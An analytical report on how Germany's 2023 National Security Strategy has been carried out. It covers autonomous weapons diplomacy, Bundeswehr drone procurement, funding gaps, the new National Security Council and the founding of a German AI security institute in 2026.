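The expert group finished in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the speaker who introduced the group's chair at a preparatory meeting said that the group had reached consensus on a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty or a set of voluntary standards. Rohrbach reports that in the final round the delegates removed a reference to ethical standards, an explicit reference to human rights, and the requirement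 that a person check targets generated by AI. They also weakened passages on when a weapon needs a new legal review, for example after a software update. She blames the United States and Russia above all. Fersen (2026), who writes for a peace-policy circle of Social Democrats, does the same in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*. The deleted check on targets would have given Germany's second tier a concrete rule.

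Before the CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules. Germany did not sponsor the proposal, although it had helped lead the effort three years earlier. That alone does not show that Germany opposed it, since a government can support a text without sponsoring it.

The proposal failed. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a stronger text. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that it could be viewed either positively or negatively. As a result,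 neither tier of Germany's policy has become law.

### What the armed forces did in the meantime

The Defence Policy Guidelines of 9 November 2023 set out the defence ministry's conclusions from the Strategy. They replaced guidelines from 2011 and made *Kriegstüchtigkeit*, or readiness for war, the standard for the Bundeswehr. That made the promised advanced capabilities more urgent than the promised guidelines for their use.

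Germany was late to adopt armed drones of any kind. The SPD held up arming the Bundeswehr's Heron TP drones in December 2020, and the Bundestag allowed it only in April 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Three years later the armed forces were testing loitering munitions from two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark. Helsing advertises that its HX-2 can search for and attack targets without a signal or a continuous data link, while a human operator can stay involved in all critical decisions. Much as in the example above, whether a person keeps control depends on how the armed forces choose to use the drone.

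The journalist Stenglin reported that the Bundeswehr had decided to buy loitering munitions while it still lacked a strategy for using AI, that industry was pressing for progress, and that the ministry had promised a concept for the autumn. The National Security Strategy did not forbid buying weapons before setting rules for them, but its promise to ensure ethical and legal standards through guidelines makes little sense if the guidelines are written after the weapon has been chosen.

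Some rules have since appeared. In August 2026 the Bundeswehr (2026) stated on its website that, under its AI strategy, people would continue to make the important decisions, with AI supporting them. The defence ministry (BMVg) also has an AI concept, which uses the definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act. That definition covers machine-based systems that operate with varying degrees of autonomy and infer how to produce outputs. It fits a drone that recognises vehicles by machine learning, but not necessarily an older weapon that fires by fixed rules. Rules for AI therefore cannot fully replace a directive on autonomy in weapons.

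The government has also become more open to autonomy. In September 2026, the investigative newsroom Correctiv reported that the Merz government considered the use of weapons without human involvement possible in principle, and that Germany was seeking more leeway for autonomous weapons internationally (Eckert 2026, *Autonome Waffen*). This does not necessarily contradict the Strategy. If control can consist of limits set before launch, a weapon can fire without any human action at that moment and still fall outside the ban. But the government's position is hard to reconcile with what many readers would understand by "human control", and it uses the leeway left by the word "completely".

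Drone swarms add to the pressure for autonomy. In a parliamentary question that the German government answered in 2026, members of the Bundestag assumed that people would no longer be able to significantly control very large swarms, and asked how Germany would keep its defences against them effective. Speed is a serious argument for autonomy when the targets are incoming drones. It is a weaker argument for a drone sent to look for people on the ground, because waiting a minute for confirmation may mean missing a target but does not leave German soldiers defenceless.

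The government told the same questioners that it had created the post of Chief AI Officer in the defence ministry's area of responsibility. The officer is in charge of bringing AI into use, but creating the post does not settle which decisions may be left to a weapon. In early December 2026 the SPD member Ralf Stegner, whose party governs with the Christian Democrats and provides the defence minister, called for clearer rules on the Bundeswehr's use of autonomous weapons. He was responding to the ministry's AI concept, according to *Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen* (2026).

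## Money, coordination and the follow-up under two governments

### No budget and no office in charge

The ministries needed money and staff to carry out what the Strategy promised, from a larger Cyberagency to guidelines for new military technologies. The Scholz government gave the Strategy neither its own budget nor an office to oversee it. On page 29 of the English edition, the government says it will strive to complete the tasks at no additional cost to the federal budget overall. The word "overall" means one ministry could spend more if another spent less. In practice, all new spending had to be offset by cuts elsewhere, and the coalition broke up over the budget in November 2024.

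The clause constrained the Bundeswehr less than the Cyberagency and the planned DATI. The Bundeswehr had a special fund that did not count towards the debt brake, the constitutional limit on government borrowing, while the other two had no such fund.

The government relied on the usual contacts between ministries to coordinate work on the Strategy. In the summer of 2023 the CDU/CSU group asked which authority was responsible for carrying it out. The government referred the group to the opening remarks of its answer, in which it named no authority. It said there that the ministries would coordinate constantly under its rules of procedure, that cooperation with the Länder was necessary, and that it intended to inform the Bundestag regularly about progress.

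The group also asked, for each strategy, who would make sure that it fitted with the other announced papers. Nearly every time, the government referred to the same remarks. It gave a specific answer only on hydrogen, where the ministries behind the national hydrogen strategy were also writing the import strategy and were therefore responsible for matching the two. That arrangement works for two papers on one subject but would not have worked for AI, because the papers that touched on it were spread over several ministries.

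The answers on money were no more specific. The government did not say how much the draft budget for 2024 set aside for the independent IT infrastructures it had promised for crises, though it mentioned that the emergency services' digital radio already provided a second channel. It treated as secret whether the intelligence services would get more money for early warning of cyberattacks. One promise had also softened within two months. In the Strategy, the government said it "will" make the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) more independent, but by August it was examining how to do this.

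Several of the announced papers did appear, most of them later than planned.

| Document | Government's plan in August 2023 | Cabinet adopted it in |
|---|---|---|
| Climate foreign policy strategy | Second half of 2023 | December 2023 |
| Guidelines for civil and military defence | By spring 2024 | June 2024 |
| Hydrogen import strategy | Second half of 2023 | July 2024 |
| Biodiversity strategy | First half of 2024 | December 2024 |
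| Climate adaptation strategy | Autumn 2024 | December 2024 |
| Space security strategy | In drafting, no date | November 2025, under Merz |

This is a better record than the opposition's phrase "announcement brochure" suggests. But none of these papers deals mainly with AI, and the closest, on cybersecurity and disinformation, were among those that had no date in 2023.

In March 2025 the outgoing Bundestag amended the Basic Law to loosen the debt brake. Federal spending on defence, civil protection, the intelligence services, the protection of IT systems and aid to countries under attack now counts towards the brake only up to one percent of GDP. The amendment responded to the war in Ukraine and to doubts about American protection, and there is no sign that the Strategy prompted it. The change made cybersecurity easier to finance but left general AI research under the old limit.

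### Praise for the idea, criticism of the execution

Supporters welcomed the broad idea of security and that a German government had, for the first time, agreed on a single text about it. Some critics agreed. Krause (2023), in *Die verpasste Chance* ("The missed opportunity"), credited the government with linking the different fields of security and with clear commitments to nuclear sharing and a European defence industry, but concluded, two days after the cabinet decision, that this first attempt had failed. She heads the department for international politics and security at the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, which is close to the CDU, then in opposition.

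Her main complaint was that the strategy did not name the means for reaching its goals, as a strategy must. She estimated that NATO's two-percent target alone would cost about 78 billion euros a year, and she could not see how the government's budget plans would pay for the rest. She also pointed to staff shortages in the security agencies, which money alone would not quickly fix. The funding clause supports her complaint. The government could have given rough costs or said what it would cut, even if a strategy cannot settle spending in advance because the Bundestag decides on it each year.

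Krause also found no order of priority among the goals, with cyber and space capabilities listed next to support for the Council of Europe. This is only partly right, because the government calls Russia the greatest threat and puts the defence of Germany and its allies above all the Bundeswehr's other tasks. It ranks little outside defence, and nothing in the technology chapter. Krause cites the attention to the Cyberagency as an example of too much detail, and says hybrid threats (hostile acts short of war, such as sabotage) get too little. But the detail on the Cyberagency is one of the more useful parts of the text for anyone checking the government's record on technology.

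Krause considered the Strategy's description of the world a "minimal consensus" among the ministries. The Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, a think tank funded by the Polish state, reached the same judgement on the Strategy. For Poland, a clear German position on Russia matters more than the number of policy fields the Strategy covers. Krause noted that the drafters' consultations abroad had left out the EU members that border Russia and Ukraine.

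The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, found the strategy's European dimension underdeveloped. Krause similarly wrote that the text reflects what the EU can already do rather than what it should become. This criticism applies more to defence than to technology, where many of the government's aims are European.

Church and peace groups wanted more weight on preventing and settling conflicts, whereas Krause wanted firmer commitments to military spending. The government defended the strategy by pointing to Integrated Security, which puts diplomacy and development policy alongside the armed forces. That answers the charge of neglect in principle, but without a budget it does not show how much weight each would get.

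The complaint from the Länder had support across parties. The CDU/CSU group argued that the document was only a strategy of the federal government, and it could cite Iris Spranger, who chaired the conference of interior ministers and belonged to Scholz's own SPD. The federal government did not dispute this, but replied that the cabinet had adopted the text as a federal government document and that the text lists the Länder among the partners needed to carry it out. But the Länder run the police and much of disaster protection, so it would have been more useful to consult them properly beforehand than to acknowledge them afterwards.

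### The National Security Council

The chance to create a National Security Council returned within about two years, sooner than Krause had thought likely, under a chancellor from the party her foundation is close to.

She traced the failure under Scholz mainly to disagreement between the Foreign Office and the Chancellery. They probably disagreed over control, because a council with its staff in the Chancellery would have strengthened a Social Democratic chancellor at the expense of a Green foreign minister. In *Faktor Mensch*, a study of the council's staffing for the Global Public Policy Institute, Meyer and Neumann (2026) write more generally that earlier governments had discussed the idea internally without success.

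Baerbock publicly argued against a council on constitutional grounds. Under Article 65 of the Basic Law, the chancellor sets policy guidelines, but each minister runs and is responsible for their own department, and the cabinet settles disputes between them. An American-style council serves a president who directs the whole executive, so it would fit badly into this system. This is a strong argument against a council that gives ministers orders, but a weaker one against a council made up of ministers. Germany had long had a council of the second kind, the Federal Security Council, a cabinet committee known mostly for its decisions on arms exports. Krause believed the government could easily have upgraded it.

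The Merz coalition's agreement promised to develop the old committee into a National Security Council while respecting ministers' responsibility for their departments. The cabinet set up the council on 27 August 2025, and the old committee ceased to exist at the start of 2026. The Bundesregierung's *Einsetzung des Kabinettausschusses Nationaler Sicherheitsrat und Geschäftsordnung des Nationalen Sicherheitsrates* (2025), a notice to parliament that includes the rules of procedure, sets out the council's tasks and powers.

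The council coordinates security policy across ministries, produces a joint assessment of the situation, develops strategy and looks for future risks. It also took over the important decisions on arms exports, and it may discuss exports of technologies with both civilian and military uses. It can make final decisions unless the Basic Law or a federal statute requires the full cabinet to decide, a limit that largely meets Baerbock's objection.

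The chancellor chairs the National Security Council. The other members are the head of the Chancellery and the ministers of finance, the interior, foreign affairs, defence, the economy, justice, digital affairs and development. The Bundeswehr's most senior officer and the heads of the intelligence services, the Federal Criminal Police and the federal police headquarters normally attend. A staff unit in the Chancellery works with liaison officers from the ministries to prepare the meetings. In August 2025, Table.Media's *National Security Council* (2025) identified Jacob Schrot as the unit's head and predicted that the new council would pay more attention to digital risks.

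The digital minister's seat on the council is an advantage for AI, but the research minister, whose ministry leads the High-Tech Agenda, is not a permanent member, and the president of the BSI is not listed as a regular participant. The council can invite both when a subject concerns them. This works if the staff unit recognises early that a question about AI also concerns research or cybersecurity, a habit that Integrated Security was supposed to create.

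The council can meet in secret and classify its decisions up to the highest level. The only decisions its rules require the government to report to the Bundestag are final approvals of arms exports. FriEnt, a German network of organisations working on peace and development, asked how parliament and outside experts would be involved, and regretted that the environment ministry was not a member. Outside involvement matters for AI too, because the public may never learn that the council has assessed a dangerous model or decided how to respond to it.

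On 11 June 2026 the Deutscher Bundestag (2026) closed a petition for a National Security Council, saying the government had met the request. The government had met it only in part. The petitioner had also wanted a law and a separate analysis unit, within the defence ministry's area, that would combine civilian and military data. The council rests on a cabinet decision, which a later cabinet could reverse, and its rules provide for a staff unit but no separate body of analysts. Meyer and Neumann warned that working in the staff unit could hold back officials' careers, and recommended that ministries plan the next post for those they send.

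By the council's first anniversary, politicians from the CDU and the Greens were calling for it to be strengthened and were open to appointing a national security adviser, according to the news report *CDU und Grüne fordern Stärkung des Nationalen Sicherheitsrats* (2026). An adviser could press ministries to follow up on decisions between meetings, but giving the adviser authority over ministers would raise the constitutional problem again.

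### The AI security institute

On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council decided to found a German AI security institute and ordered a review of the laws that secure essential supplies in a crisis, as *Nationaler Sicherheitsrat will KI-Sicherheitsinstitut gründen* (2026) reported. According to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the institute is meant to bring together Germany's capacity to analyse what modern AI models can do, including their risks, and to work with similar institutes abroad.

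The institute does not seem to have grown out of the Strategy. The most detailed account, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* by Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), traces it to a statement that Germany endorsed in Seoul in May 2024, in which governments pledged to support such institutes and connect them. The Scholz government made that pledge, and the Merz government acted on it two years later. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, gives a more immediate reason for urgency in its position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026). It points to the new hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos and argues that the German government did not know in enough detail what the most advanced models can do.

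The council discussed AI again on 6 July, and the institute officially began work in Berlin on 31 August. It opened without a photo call or ceremony, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). The digital and interior ministries set it up together, according to the government announcement reported in invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026).

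The institute is initially "virtual", meaning it works through people already employed elsewhere. The BSI contributes expertise on security, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks. The Federal Network Agency covers safety; it regulates telecommunications and energy networks and has a central role in enforcing the EU's AI Act in Germany. The institute is to assess the risks and opportunities of advanced models, advise the government, cooperate with partners such as France and Britain, and pass security findings on to companies and civil society, but it has no power to regulate.

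Pralle and colleagues, whose article the Institute for Law & AI also published, see a problem in this arrangement. The institute built around the two agencies will need AI companies to show it unreleased models and confidential information about them. But both agencies can enforce rules against companies, so a developer might fear that voluntarily disclosing a weakness would trigger an investigation. The researchers therefore suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies, without identifying the developer. That is sensible for an independent institute but very hard to follow while the agencies' own staff are doing the work.

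There is still a case for starting with the BSI, which already has specialists and secure facilities. A new agency might have taken years to hire its first testers. But the conflict of roles will matter more the longer the arrangement lasts.

Funding and staffing for the German institute are as uncertain as they were for the Strategy. Pralle and colleagues give no official figure for its budget or staff. They report that Britain's AI Security Institute receives 66 million pounds a year, has priority access to computing power and pays better than the rest of the civil service. Proposals for the German institute range from 60 million to at least 75 million euros a year. The digital minister has promised "top expertise from world-class experts", but ordinary public-sector salaries are unlikely to attract many of them.

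The researchers prefer a limited company owned by the federal government, like SPRIND. By law, SPRIND can pay above public-sector rates where there are compelling reasons, and can manage 30 percent of its annual allocation more freely, including by carrying money into later years. An AI institute would benefit from both freedoms, since its research priorities can change within months. The Bundestag would have to grant them by law, because the company form alone does not provide them. In July 2026 the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the permanent legal form.

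The range of risks the institute will cover is also undecided. Pralle and colleagues read the council's June decision as mainly about cybersecurity. German proposals for the institute would add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk that people lose control of an AI system. A narrow mandate would stay close to the 2023 Strategy's single sentence on AI, but one as broad as these proposals would go well beyond it. The digital ministry has announced a second phase with more subjects and more capacity, but has not set the limits.

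The location for that phase is undecided too. Saarland wanted the institute in Saarbrücken and offered to pay its rent for a time, while Bavaria campaigned for Munich. Berlin seems the better choice for an institute that is supposed to brief ministers at short notice, sometimes on classified material, even though Germany often spreads federal bodies across the country and Saarbrücken has strong AI and cybersecurity research.

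### Is the 2023 text still in force?

As a cabinet decision, the Strategy has no expiry date. The Merz government does not appear to have withdrawn it, and had not published a successor by early December 2026. It therefore formally remains Germany's National Security Strategy, although the current government did not write it and can depart from it without saying so.

The Strategy's main idea has lasted better than the document itself. The council's rules of procedure refer to an "integrated security policy" spanning internal, external, economic and digital security, which is close to the Strategy's wording. The Merz coalition may have taken the phrase from the Strategy or from a much older debate about joined-up security policy.

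The case for a new strategy rests largely on changes in American policy. A working paper from the Federal Academy for Security Policy, BAKS (2025), urged the government to update the Strategy because the Trump administration had called American loyalty to NATO into question. For the same reason, a new strategy would have to set out how far Germany can still rely on American AI models and chips.

It is unclear whether anyone is writing one. The council would be the natural body to do it, since its duties include developing strategy. It can keep its agendas secret, so drafting could begin without public notice. Its known business has been more immediate. On 3 November 2026 it discussed NATO's defence plans and Germany's contribution to them, according to *Nationaler Sicherheitsrat berät über Nato-Verteidigungsplanungen* (2026).
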